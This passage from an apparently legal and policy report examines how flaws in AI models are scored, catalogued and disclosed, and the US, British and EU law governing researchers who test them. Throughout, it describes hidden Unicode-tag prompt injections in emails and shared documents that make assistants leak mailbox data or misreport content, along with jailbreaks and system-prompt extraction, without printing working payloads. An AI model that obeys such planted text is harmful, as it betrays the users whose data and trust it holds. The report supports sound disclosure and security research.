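rounded up to one decimal place. L is 0.77 for an attack of low complexity and 0.44 for high complexity. U is 0.85 if the victim does nothing and 0.62 if the victim has to take part.

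| Complexity | Victim takes part | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No | 7.5 |
| Low | Yes | 6.5 |
| High | No | 5.9 |
| High | Yes | 5.3 |

The two published scores match the low-complexity rows exactly, which suggests that Microsoft's score reflects the victim's click and the database's does not. The same disagreement can arise with conventional software, but assistants make it harder to decide what to count, because asking for a summary of one's email is both an action by the victim and the product's normal use.

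The CVSS formula does not include a success rate, so an analyst has to decide whether an injection that works 60% of the time has low or high attack complexity. Choosing high lowers the score for a no-click data theft from 7.5 to 5.9. An attack that works 10% of the time and one that works 49% of the time could get the same score, although an attacker would much prefer the second.

To score a flaw, the analyst also has to know what the attacker can reach. MITRE describes the consequences of CWE-1427 as "entirely contextual", depending on the system around the model. Hidden text might produce a silly answer in a chatbot with no tools, but it could empty a mailbox if the model can use email. Scoring the application solves part of this problem, but the analyst would still need to revise the score whenever the vendor connected a new tool or installed a model that followed hidden tags more readily,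 as with Gemini 2.5.

### One number or many

Products that share vulnerable code share one CVE identifier; otherwise, each should get its own. Claude and Gemini are separate products, so a single jailbreak prompt that works on both would need two identifiers, if it qualified at all. The identifiers themselves would not show that the flaws are related.

The CVE programme has another rule for products that build on someone else's technology. Each vulnerable product gets its own number if developers can use the technology securely, but all of them share one if no secure way exists. Developers can filter tag characters, so each application that doesn't should have its own number. David C of the NCSC argues that prompt injection in general has no complete fix, which suggests one number for the model. But he also advises limiting the model's powers, which suggests one for each application that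 fails to do so.

Giving each application its own CVE identifier seems more useful, because a particular developer can then see what to change. But the catalogue could fill with hundreds of near-identical records, none of them assigned to the model maker, who might have blocked the characters for everyone. In 2021, MITRE avoided this for Trojan Source by assigning its two CVE identifiers to the Unicode specification.

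When a vendor that is a CNA learns of a vulnerability in a component it uses, it must notify the component's supplier, if the supplier is also a CNA, and let the supplier decide first whether to assign a CVE identifier. Now that Anthropic is a CNA, this rule could apply to Microsoft when Copilot runs on Claude. Microsoft would first have to accept that the vulnerability was in the model, and neither company has much reason to volunteer that.

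### A shared report and a centre to pass it on

A CVE identifier helps people refer to a flaw but does not deliver the report to those affected. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three changes, partly because jailbreaks and other flaws can transfer from one company's system to another's. Researchers would use a standard flaw report and follow agreed rules when testing. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept more than conventional security bugs and protect researchers legally, an idea that builds on a 2024 proposal for a safe harbour. Better infrastructure, such as a coordination centre, would send each report to everyone it may affect.

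Hidden tags would have been a good first case. In early 2024, Rehberger could have sent the centre one report with a harmless test string, the models he had tried and how many times it had worked. The centre could have forwarded it to every model maker and to companies such as Sourcegraph and Amazon that were building assistants on other companies' models. In the summer of 2025, he was still reporting the same behaviour to the makers of one coding assistant after another.

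In April 2025, CERT/CC published a single note about "Inception", a jailbreak technique that worked on chatbots from several competing companies. A coordinator can therefore handle a shared jailbreak even though most of the vendors' bounties would pay nothing for it and it would probably not qualify for a CVE identifier under the current rules. CERT/CC can describe a problem and contact the vendors, but it cannot make them agree on what counts as fixed.

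Other parts of the proposal have progressed unevenly. Longpre's later work on FLARE-AI found that reporting forms still omit basic details about the model. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* supports adding AI vulnerability standards to the CVE programme and mentions a planned AI-ISAC, a centre where companies would share threat information.

The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is more concrete, but it is meant for flaws that AI companies' models help find in other people's software. For six months, selected companies can assign CVE identifiers to these flaws. They must supply reproducible evidence, have a person check each finding and, where feasible, propose a fix. They may not assign identifiers to flaws in products whose suppliers are already CNAs, so if a participant found a flaw in Claude, Anthropic would decide whether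 to assign one. The pilot has no criteria for flaws in models themselves.

### Volume, triviality and unfixable flaws

A centre that accepted every AI flaw could quickly receive more reports than it could read. In July 2026 the CVE Program (2026) held a forum on AI-assisted bug hunting, and more than 700 people registered. Participants complained of duplicates, false positives and reports so long that real findings were hard to assess. Bugs can also be found much faster than they are fixed. Anthropic (2026) had sent maintainers 5,087 findings by 2 November, of which they had patched 629, or about one in eight. These are mostly bugs in conventional software, some of the reports were recent, and some may be false.

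A shared centre would add some reports and remove others. If five researchers send the same hidden-text flaw to six vendors, the vendors have to read 30 reports between them. A centre could merge these into one report and forward it to all six. It would need funding for enough staff to recognise duplicates. The saving also depends on vendors trusting the centre's checks instead of repeating them all.

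Trivial reports are harder to exclude, because Longpre and colleagues define a flaw broadly enough to include any breach of an implicit policy. The pirate verse in MITRE's example might count as a flaw. At the forum, Ray Carney of Tenable pointed out that a CVE record identifies a vulnerability but doesn't set its priority for fixing. A centre could likewise record small flaws and forward only those that meet a vendor's chosen threshold.

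Publishing a flaw that nobody can fully fix may help attackers. The case for publishing is still strong for indirect prompt injection, because customers can disconnect an assistant from their email or require approval before it acts, but only if they know about the risk. The public has no such defence against a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon, and the people at risk are not the model's users. A centre could tell other model makers privately and publish only that a flaw exists, which companies it affects and when they responded. The CVE Program's rules would allow this, because a record needs a public reference with enough information to support it, but not a working attack.

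Even a well-run centre could not authorise the tests that a report is based on, so a researcher who tries one prompt on six companies' models still needs permission from each company.

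## United States law: computer access, copyright and terms of service

In the United States, a researcher who enters hidden characters into a public chatbot without the vendor's permission is probably not committing a crime. She is more likely to lose her account, which the vendor can close without going to court. Her legal risk grows if her text reaches a stranger's AI assistant, or if she keeps testing after the vendor tells her to stop.

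### Typing odd text into one's own account

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. Most of its offences require that someone accessed a computer "without authorization" or "exceeded authorized access". The second term means going from a part of the computer they are allowed to use into a part they are not. Prosecutors can bring charges under the Act, and injured companies can sue. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) points out that the Act has no exemption for research.

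For years, many courts held that using a computer in any way its owner had forbidden exceeded authorised access. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), companies could therefore use a criminal statute to sue people who broke a website's terms of service. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) argued against this reading because it turned breaches of contract into crimes. It also questioned whether such terms prevent attacks, since ordinary users do not read them and sophisticated attackers are unlikely to care.

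The Supreme Court rejected the broad reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database that his job entitled him to use. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to enter that part of the computer, whatever his reason. It did not decide whether a contract, as well as a technical barrier, can put an area off limits.

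On this reading, the self-only and banned-content tests look safe, because the researcher has a valid login and the chat box is meant to receive text. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* repeats a rule of thumb from the legal scholars Park and Albert that there is no violation if everything the researcher reaches is public or accessible with credentials issued to her. Hidden characters don't change this, because liability depends on what she accesses, not on how strange her input looks.

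Input is harder to judge when it makes the system return something the researcher could not otherwise reach. The parcel researcher also typed into a public box, but the page returned another customer's address, and a public form hardly gives everyone permission to read that. The same reasoning should apply if hidden text makes a chatbot disclose another customer's files. The case for unauthorized access is much weaker if the model only repeats its system prompt, because little except the model's training keeps the prompt from the user.

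In *Ignore Safety Directions: Violate the CFAA?*, Kendra Albert, Jonathon Penney and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar ask whether attacks on AI violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, which cites their paper, still describes the Act's application to such attacks as a significant open question.

### Planting text for someone else's assistant

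A real attacker who used the data-theft method would send an email, and the victim's assistant would collect the data with the victim's permissions, so the attacker would never log in to the victim's account. A defence that the assistant was authorised to open the mailbox seems weak, because the attacker uses the assistant as a tool to obtain data from an account he may not enter. The Justice Department gives a similar example of a case it might prosecute, in which someone is allowed to use only his own account on a web service but gets into another person's.

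The researcher avoids most of this risk by owning both accounts, because she then has valid credentials for everything the assistant opens. The usual bounty rule that researchers test only their own accounts therefore protects researchers as well as the vendor's customers.

The Act also makes it an offence to knowingly send a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally cause unauthorised damage to a computer. This offence does not depend on access. Damage means impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. *Van Buren* was about access, so it does not settle how far this offence extends.

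An email that makes a stranger's assistant delete an inbox easily fits the damage offence. An invitation that makes the assistant misdescribe a meeting is a less clear case, because the stored invitation is unchanged and only the assistant's description is false. A prosecutor could still argue that a false description impairs the integrity of information, and the sender might then face a hacking charge over behaviour that Google declined to treat as a security bug. The risk is remote for a researcher whose test misleads only herself. A company that sues under the Act usually has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, although the cost of investigating the incident can count towards it.

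The closest lawsuits are between competitors. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, a medical-information AI service, sued its rival Pathway under the CFAA, copyright law and contract law. It accused Pathway of using stolen credentials and dozens of prompt injections to take trade secrets. In its motion to dismiss, Pathway (2025) argued that the CFAA does not apply to public websites and that OpenEvidence had not shown that Pathway obtained any "computer information". Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence dropped the suit that October, after Doximity, which OpenEvidence was also suing, bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence then settled with Veracity Health, which left only the suit against Doximity.

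Neither of the two finished suits decided whether prompt injection is unauthorised access. They would have been poor precedents for an honest tester anyway, because someone who logs in with stolen credentials risks liability under the CFAA whatever they type afterwards.

### The Justice Department's charging policy

Since May 2022, the US Department of Justice has instructed federal prosecutors to decline cases against people who did, and meant to do, good-faith security research. Section *9-48.000* of its manual for prosecutors defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability in good faith. The researcher must work in a way designed to avoid harm and use the findings primarily to improve the safety or security of that kind of device or online service, or of its users. Looking for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify.

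Another part of the policy, which probably matters more to people who test chatbots, bars prosecutors from bringing a case for exceeding authorised access solely because someone broke the terms of a web service that lets the public register without human intervention. The limit on access must generally exist in code or configuration, not just in a contract. The Department's example is a person who embellishes an online dating profile against the site's rules, which breaks a contract but is not a federal crime.

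Under the policy, however, even a technical barrier that failed can help prove that the defendant knew she was not allowed in. A vendor might describe a model's refusals or an upload filter as such a barrier. But the prosecutor must also show that the defendant entered an area closed to her. John Russell got a forbidden file past Copilot's upload check, but he apparently stayed inside his own session, so a case against someone like him would be hard to make.

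The policy guides federal prosecutors and creates no rights that a defendant can enforce in court. It has no effect on civil claims under the CFAA, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes, so a vendor can sue a researcher whom the Justice Department would not charge. States have their own computer-crime laws and prosecutors. The Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for legal protection of security research, issued a position statement on state charging policies in August 2023, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *What We Do*.

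It is also uncertain whether the definition covers flaws in what a model writes. The Department took the definition from the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. In 2024 another federal agency asked the Register to read "security flaw or vulnerability" broadly enough to include biased or discriminatory output, and she declined. Her decision does not bind prosecutors, and the Department's own computer-crime section had written to the Office that April to stress the value of research into AI trustworthiness. Still, a defendant would be in a much better position if the flaw were one that everyone accepts as a security flaw.

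The likely position of the four test reports under the Act and the policy is as follows.

| Report | Access risk if she uses only her own accounts | Whether it concerns a "security flaw" |
|---|---|---|
| Self-only | Low | Arguable, if a stranger could have planted the text |
| Misleading-answer | Low | Arguable, though Google called it social engineering |
| Data-theft | Low, but serious if she uses a stranger's account | Yes |
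| Banned-content | Low | Doubtful |

A vendor's classification can therefore affect a researcher's legal position as well as her reward. If Google or Microsoft has publicly stated that a type of report is not a security matter, a researcher who tests for it will find it harder to argue that her work is security research. This matters less for jailbreaks, because typing a prompt into one's own account is unlikely to be an offence anyway.

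### Copyright law and the refused exemption

Section 1201 of the Copyright Act, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), forbids people to circumvent a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a DVD. Computer programs can be copyrighted works, so a researcher who bypasses such a measure to study software may violate section 1201 even if her use of the software is otherwise legal. Every three years the Librarian of Congress adopts temporary exemptions on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights.

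One exemption covers good-faith security research, but only on a lawfully acquired device or with the authorisation of the system's owner or operator. A researcher can buy a television to test its software, but a hosted chatbot runs on the vendor's computers, so testing it requires the vendor's permission, which would leave little need for the exemption.

In the 2024 proceeding, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and others asked the Register to include other harmful output. The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Letter* (2024) argued that the many signatures on an open letter showed how widely researchers feared working without the protection that security research has. Opponents included an app-industry association and the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They objected that the proposal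 was too broad and that terms of service, not technical locks, were stopping the research.

In the US Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Register's Recommendation* (2024), the Register called the research valuable and probably noninfringing. She considered three kinds of barrier and agreed with the opponents that section 1201 was not what prevented the research.

| Barrier | How researchers get past it | The Register's conclusion |
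|---|---|---|
| Account login | Open a new account, or use a colleague's | A login does control access, but using valid credentials does not circumvent it |
| Rate limit | Add delays between requests, or change IP address | Not an access control; adding delays is closer to obeying the limit |
| Guardrails, such as filters, system prompts and safety training | Write jailbreak prompts | Not an access control, and the prompts do not appear to circumvent anything |

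Her reasoning about guardrails is the most relevant to hidden text. Legally, a measure controls access if a person must supply information or go through a process to get in. A login requires a password, whereas an almost unlimited variety of prompts will pass a guardrail. The model also processes a jailbreak prompt like any other, so the prompt does not disable the safeguard or go around it.

She thought the attack closest to conventional circumvention was adding seemingly random text to the end of a forbidden request, but she doubted that even this would count. Using hidden characters would probably not count either. Even an exact filter for tag characters lets all ordinary text through, so a researcher who gets past it with zero-width characters has not bypassed an access control on any copyrighted work.

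The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises on the exemptions, agreed with the Register of Copyrights about accounts and rate limits but not about all jailbreaks. In its view, a researcher circumvents a technical measure if she uses a jailbreak to extract a system prompt that the model has learned not to reveal. If the NTIA is right, a researcher could break federal law by extracting a prompt this way, which Microsoft does not count as finding a vulnerability. The Register's view seems better, since a model's learned tendency not to repeat a text is not much like a lock.

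#### Whether the refusal helped researchers

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the Office's reasoning that prompt injection, jailbreak prompts and new accounts do not by themselves violate section 1201. The Register also had a good argument against granting an unneeded exemption, since doing so could imply that similar work outside the exemption was illegal.

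Her finding that section 1201 had not deterred research is less well supported. She noted that the supporters named no project that anyone had abandoned because of it, and that many published studies had tested commercial chatbots without apparent trouble. But published studies leave out researchers who dropped a project, for example on a university lawyer's advice, and those researchers may not want to describe the episode to a government office. The NTIA gave more weight to academics' general statements about a chilling effect. It also argued that fear of section 1201 matters even where a contract already forbids the research, because the penalty for breaking a contract may be lower.

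The recommendation also does not bind the courts, and the Register repeatedly limited her conclusions to a thin record. This matters most for automated testing. A researcher who needs a hundred runs to show that an attack works half the time will probably write a script, which the website may try to block. Reddit sued SerpApi, which sells tools for collecting web data, and the AI search company Perplexity, and a federal court largely refused to dismiss the section 1201 claims. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the court found that CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from software) and bot detection count as access controls, even when human visitors can see the same content. This early ruling decided whether Reddit's claims could proceed, not whether anyone had broken the law.

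In December 2025, however, another court dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's circumvention claims against OpenAI over robots.txt, a file in which a website asks automated visitors to stay away (Stein, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*). *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) explains that ignoring the file does not violate section 1201.

The two rulings are compatible because a CAPTCHA blocks visitors until they answer it, while robots.txt is only a request. A researcher who wants many runs would be wise to pay for the vendor's API, which is meant for software, instead of writing a script to bypass the chat page's bot detection.

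The US Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) states that the Register intends to renew every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which will get a full review. The security-research exemption should therefore continue until October 2030. The Office has sorted the petitions for new or expanded exemptions, along with the medical-device exemption, into ten classes. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March.

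In 2024 the Register invited AI researchers to return if they could show that section 1201 was hindering them. Their best evidence would be a specific project that someone dropped on legal advice. The Reddit ruling might also help them, at least for tests that must get past bot detection, because it makes the fear of a lawsuit more reasonable than it was in 2024.

### Bans and contract claims

Most vendors can suspend an account under their own terms without a court's approval. The best-documented case in the 2024 proceeding concerns Reid Southen, who investigated whether the image generator Midjourney reproduced copyrighted pictures. Midjourney banned him after he reported his first results. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and Midjourney banned those too and kept his subscription fees. It also changed its terms to threaten legal action or a permanent ban against users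 who try to violate intellectual property rights.

Baidu suspended researchers' accounts after repeated failed jailbreak attempts on its chatbot Ernie. The researchers had to leave Ernie out of their main study and ran only a small experiment on it. They reported no trouble testing chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Tim Boucher, an online-safety researcher unconnected with the Trojan Source work, told the Copyright Office that an AI service had banned him for testing it for flaws such as bias and harmful content. None of these bans involved hidden characters.

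In their 2024 proposal for a safe harbour, Longpre and colleagues put the cost of repeated account suspensions at hundreds of dollars and added that companies may block a researcher's credit card and email address. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office, found no support for the figure. Losing access may be the greater harm, since an academic who studies one model may need the same account for all their other work. The Register accepted that this risk alone could discourage people, which was one of her reasons for thinking an exemption would not help.

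Vendors have legitimate reasons to suspend accounts quickly. Jailbreak attempts look the same whether they come from an academic or a criminal, and the vendor pays for the computing power they use. These reasons are weaker grounds for permanent suspension, because a vendor could restore the account once the researcher has explained her work. The Hacking Policy Council complained that researchers fear suspension without a chance to appeal.

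Opening a second account after a ban, as Southen did, may be safe under copyright law and still expose a researcher to a claim of access without authorisation under the CFAA. The Register found that it does not circumvent anything under section 1201, but added that this was not approval of the conduct. Under the Justice Department's CFAA charging policy, breaking a site's terms does not automatically end a person's authorisation, but an express withdrawal does, such as an unambiguous cease-and-desist letter that the person receives and understands. A clearly worded ban notice might have the same effect.

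A vendor can also sue for breach of contract, as OpenEvidence did. The vendor does not have to show that the tester got past a technical barrier, so this is the easiest claim to make against someone who typed hidden characters in breach of the terms. The claim is usually not worth much, because contract damages compensate for loss and a few hundred harmless prompts from a paying customer cause very little. A lawsuit would also draw attention to the flaw. The researcher's greater worry is the cost of defending herself, which can be many times the damages.

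An exemption from section 1201 would not have changed any of this. As a lawyer for the opponents pointed out at the 2024 hearing, the Copyright Office cannot release researchers from their contracts. Protection against a ban or a contract claim has to come mainly from the vendor's promises, and HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research offers standard wording for them.

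## British and European law

Britain's main hacking law has no exception for security research, and the government's promised reform may help very few people who test AI systems. European Union law requires some software makers to accept vulnerability reports and fix the flaws, but each member state decides whether to prosecute the people who report them. Belgium and Portugal protect these people by statute if they meet strict conditions.

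### The offence of unauthorised access

Under section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. Section 17 makes access unauthorised when someone has neither the right to control that access nor consent from someone who has that right. The offence requires intent to gain access, but the reason for wanting access does not matter. NCC Group, a security company that campaigns for reform, is therefore only partly right when it complains that the Act bans unauthorised access whatever the intent or motive.

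*Computer Misuse Act Conundrums* (Raywood, 2019) describes the conviction of Daniel Cuthbert, a security practitioner. Cuthbert donated to a tsunami appeal on New Year's Eve 2004, then suspected that the website was fake. He added a few characters to its address to see whether he could reach other folders. He could not, but the attempt set off an alarm, and a London court fined him £400. The judge expressed regret, but the Computer Misuse Act did not allow him to acquit Cuthbert on the basis of good intentions.

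Cuthbert's case closely resembles typing hidden characters into a public chatbot. He entered odd text where the public could enter text, and he got nothing. An American researcher who types hidden characters into a chatbot from her own account is probably safe under *Van Buren*. A British researcher is probably safe too if she only wants to see how the model replies, because she has permission to use it. If she hopes it will reveal something she isn't allowed to see, she depends much more on the vendor's consent.

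A disclosure policy that authorises testing gives that consent. The ambiguity of "out of scope" is therefore more serious in Britain than elsewhere, because research on an excluded flaw could be a crime if the vendor meant to withhold permission as well as payment. A tester who honestly misread the policy could argue that she did not know her access was unauthorised, but a court might not believe her.

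Prosecutors can still decide not to bring a case, and the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Computer Misuse Act*, has a section on the public interest. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports that a researcher told a senior police officer he had entered a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer told him not to worry because prosecutors would consider the public interest. The article also includes the industry's reply that nobody can get insurance or instruct staff based on such an assurance.

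### Hidden text in a document that someone else's assistant reads

No British court appears to have decided a case in which a researcher shares a document containing an instruction in tag characters and a stranger asks an assistant to summarise it. How the Act applies therefore has to be worked out from its wording and from older cases about other technology.

If the instruction tells the assistant to send the stranger's files to the person who wrote the document, section 1 fits well. Under section 17, a person secures access to data by causing a computer to output it, so the writer does not have to log in to anything. The stranger allowed the assistant to open the files, but did not allow the writer to receive them. The attack doesn't have to work, because the writer commits the offence once she causes a computer to perform a function with the necessary intent and knowledge. She may therefore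 have committed it even if the assistant reads the instruction and refuses it.

An instruction that only falsifies the summary is harder to fit under section 1, because she obtains no data. Section 3 fits better. It covers unauthorised acts done with intent to impair the operation of a program or the reliability of data, or with recklessness about doing so. The maximum sentence is ten years, against two for section 1. The stored document is exactly what she wrote, so its data is arguably no less reliable. But a prosecutor could argue, without stretching the wording very far, that an assistant is not operating properly when it misreports a document because a stranger told it to.

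She might answer that anyone who opens a shared document consents to their software reading it. The High Court considered a similar argument in *DPP v Lennon* (2006), about a teenager who sent roughly five million emails to his former employer. The court accepted that the owner of a mail server ordinarily consents to receiving email, but held that this consent did not cover messages sent to disrupt the system rather than to communicate with anyone. Hidden text falls between the two, since it does communicate, but with the assistant and without the recipient's knowledge. A court that followed *Lennon* would probably find that the recipient had not consented to it.

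The researcher in the four test reports avoids most of this because she acts as the victim in her own tests and can consent to what happens to her own files. She still needs the vendor's consent for what she does to its servers.

Publishing a tool carries a separate risk under section 3A, which makes it an offence to supply an article, including a program or data, believing that someone is likely to use it to commit one of these offences. A page that converts text to tag characters has many innocent uses, so a conviction seems unlikely. A ready-made email that steals the contents of a mailbox would be much harder to defend.

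### The promised defence

For years the government resisted an exception for researchers. Computer Weekly's *Vallance rejects latest charge to reform UK hacking laws* reports that the science minister, Patrick Vallance, turned down amendments from two members of the House of Lords because criminals might exploit them as a loophole. The position changed on 3 December 2025, when the security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced that the government was looking at a "statutory defence" that would let researchers find and share vulnerabilities (Computer Weekly, 2025). Under such a defence, the police could still investigate researchers, who would have to prove the defence in court if prosecuted.

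In February 2026 the opposition proposed adding a review of the need for a defence to the cybersecurity bill then before Parliament (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). In the King's Speech of 13 May, the government instead placed reform of the Computer Misuse Act in a National Security Bill, alongside new powers to control the behaviour of cyber criminals (Computer Weekly, *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*). That bill was still "forthcoming" when peers debated the cybersecurity bill in the summer (CyberUp Campaign, *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill*). The cybersecurity bill had reached its closing stages by 24 November, when MPs considered the Lords' amendments (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026). A researcher planning a test at the end of 2026 should therefore assume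 that she has no special defence.

The defence might not help her once it is introduced. People briefed on the plans told The Record in May that it would cover only scanning internet-facing systems, and only by British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council. About 300 people, or 0.4% of the cyber security workforce, have this accreditation. Researchers would have to do the scanning themselves and stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability. The Home Office replied that it was still refining the proposal, so the final version may be broader.

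On those terms the defence would exclude almost all research on hidden text, because sending an invitation to an assistant is not scanning. The duty to stop is a worse problem for language models than for ordinary software, because one success is weak evidence. The parcel researcher could stop after one address and still have a convincing report. But someone who stopped after one hijacked reply could not tell OpenAI how often the attack worked, and OpenAI would be entitled to reject the report. The requirement to test in person would also make it risky to use a script for a hundred runs, or an AI agent.

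The CyberUp Campaign, which represents parts of the security industry, wants courts to consider a person's conduct instead of their job. Under its framework, described in Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026), a defendant would have to show that the benefits of her work outweighed the harms, that she took reasonable steps to limit the risk, and that she acted in good faith and was competent. A researcher who ran a hidden-text test between two of her own accounts would pass easily. The government is reasonably worried about loopholes, since a thief can also claim to have been doing research, but a thief would struggle to use this defence because he would have to explain why he never told the vendor.

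### British advice on AI safeguards

The law has not changed, but British officials have encouraged AI companies to invite the testing that it puts at risk. In 2025 the NCSC and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, published AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*. It gives advice on safeguard bypasses, which are ways of getting past the protections that stop a model from helping with something harmful. The banned-content report is an example. The advice does not deal specifically with indirect prompt injection.

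The two bodies broadly support public programmes for reporting bypasses, with or without a reward. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports their recommendation that a developer define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success, and deal with the weaknesses it can find itself before opening the programme. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique IDs, roughly as Microsoft's conversation ID allows. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* summarises the advice that a company without mature security processes should establish those first, because otherwise its staff may mishandle the reports. The advice draws partly on AISI's experience of judging a public contest in which people attacked AI agents.

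The document's open questions are more interesting than its recommendations. The NCSC and AISI ask how to judge a bypass's severity without knowing where the model will run, and how companies could cooperate on attacks that transfer between models. Microsoft can judge severity for Copilot because it knows what Copilot can reach. A company that sells access to a model through an API often doesn't know what the model can reach. That uncertainty justifies asking reporters about consequences, but not rejecting reports that can't show any.

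This is advice and gives nobody permission to test. The NCSC's general guide for organisations, the *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, contains a sample disclosure policy that explicitly gives researchers no permission to act in any way inconsistent with the law. Since the law depends on whether the owner gave permission, a company that copies the sample gives the researcher little extra protection. GitHub's explicit authorisation would protect her better under the British Act.

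### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in every member state, requires makers of "products with digital elements" to have and enforce a coordinated disclosure policy, publish a contact address, and fix vulnerabilities without delay, normally with free security updates. Once an update is available, they must also publish a description of the flaw, its severity and what users should do. These duties apply from 11 December 2027.

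Amazon's decision not to publish an advisory for its coding assistant would be hard to reconcile with the last of these duties. The regulation lets a maker delay publication until users have had a chance to install the update, but it contains no general permission to fix a flaw silently.

Reporting duties took effect earlier, on 11 September 2026, and they extend to products already on sale. A maker that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning to the national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other mitigation becoming available. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. None of the four test reports would trigger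 these duties, because the only attacker is a researcher testing her own accounts. Anyone may still report a vulnerability to the authorities voluntarily, so she can do so if a vendor ignores her.

Whether the regulation covers a language model depends on how people access the model. A product can be hardware or software. It includes processing on a remote server if the maker designed the processing software, or had it designed under its responsibility, and the product could not perform one of its functions without that processing. The recitals, which explain the regulation's purpose, exclude websites that do not support such a product.

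| What the researcher tests | Likely position under the regulation |
|---|---|
| A chatbot that exists only as a website | Outside |
| The vendor's own phone or desktop app, with the vendor's model on its servers | Inside, including the part of the service the app needs |
| A coding extension that calls another company's model | The extension is inside; the other company's model probably is not |
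| A model that a company gives away outside any commercial activity | Outside |

No court appears to have tested these readings of the text on a language model, and they lead to an odd result. Claude Code looks like a product because people install it, while claude.ai in a browser looks like a website. The regulation is therefore less likely to cover claude.ai, even though Rehberger found protection against hidden text in skills only in Claude Code. The servers behind claude.ai may still fall within scope if they also support Anthropic's phone app.

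The third row is also relevant to the argument over who should filter tag characters. The extension's maker must assess its product's risks and cannot excuse an unfiltered input by blaming someone else's model. The company best placed to remove the characters for everyone may have no duty to do so under this regulation.

EU law defines a "vulnerability" as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. The word "susceptibility" fits a model that obeys invisible text fairly well. The definition of a cyber threat is broad enough to include events that could harm a system's users, so a report about a misleading answer is more likely to qualify under EU law than under Google's or Microsoft's rules.

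But the breadth causes a problem. From December 2027, makers must release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities where their risk assessment shows that the requirement applies. If David C of the NCSC is right that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and if every susceptibility to it counts as a vulnerability, no email assistant could comply. Regulators will presumably avoid that result. They could treat a model's general susceptibility to prompt injection as a risk for the maker to limit, and reserve "vulnerability" for specific failures, such as a missing tag filter or an assistant that sends data without asking. That would match how companies already assign CVE identifiers. However, vendors may act first and define "vulnerability" to exclude prompt injection altogether, and the regulation gives them a new reason to try.

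### What the AI Act's code promises evaluators

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to test them adversarially and to assess and reduce the risks, but it does not create a general channel for reporting flaws in models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can meet these duties. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused.

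In the code's chapter on safety and security, signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and to versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories also agree not to train on the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, and not to take "legal or technical retaliation" against them for testing or for publishing what they find. Technical retaliation presumably includes closing an evaluator's account, which would make this promise stronger than most vendors' safe harbours.

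The evaluators have to meet conditions in return:

- They must not deliberately disrupt the service, or deliberately access or misuse confidential user data in breach of EU law.
- They must not use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public, or use their findings to threaten anyone.
- They must follow the company's published disclosure procedure, which may not hold up publication for more than 30 business days except in unusual cases, such as findings that would materially increase a systemic risk.

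Thirty business days is about six weeks, so an evaluator under the code should be able to publish sooner than a bug bounty researcher bound by OpenAI's or Anthropic's open-ended secrecy rules.

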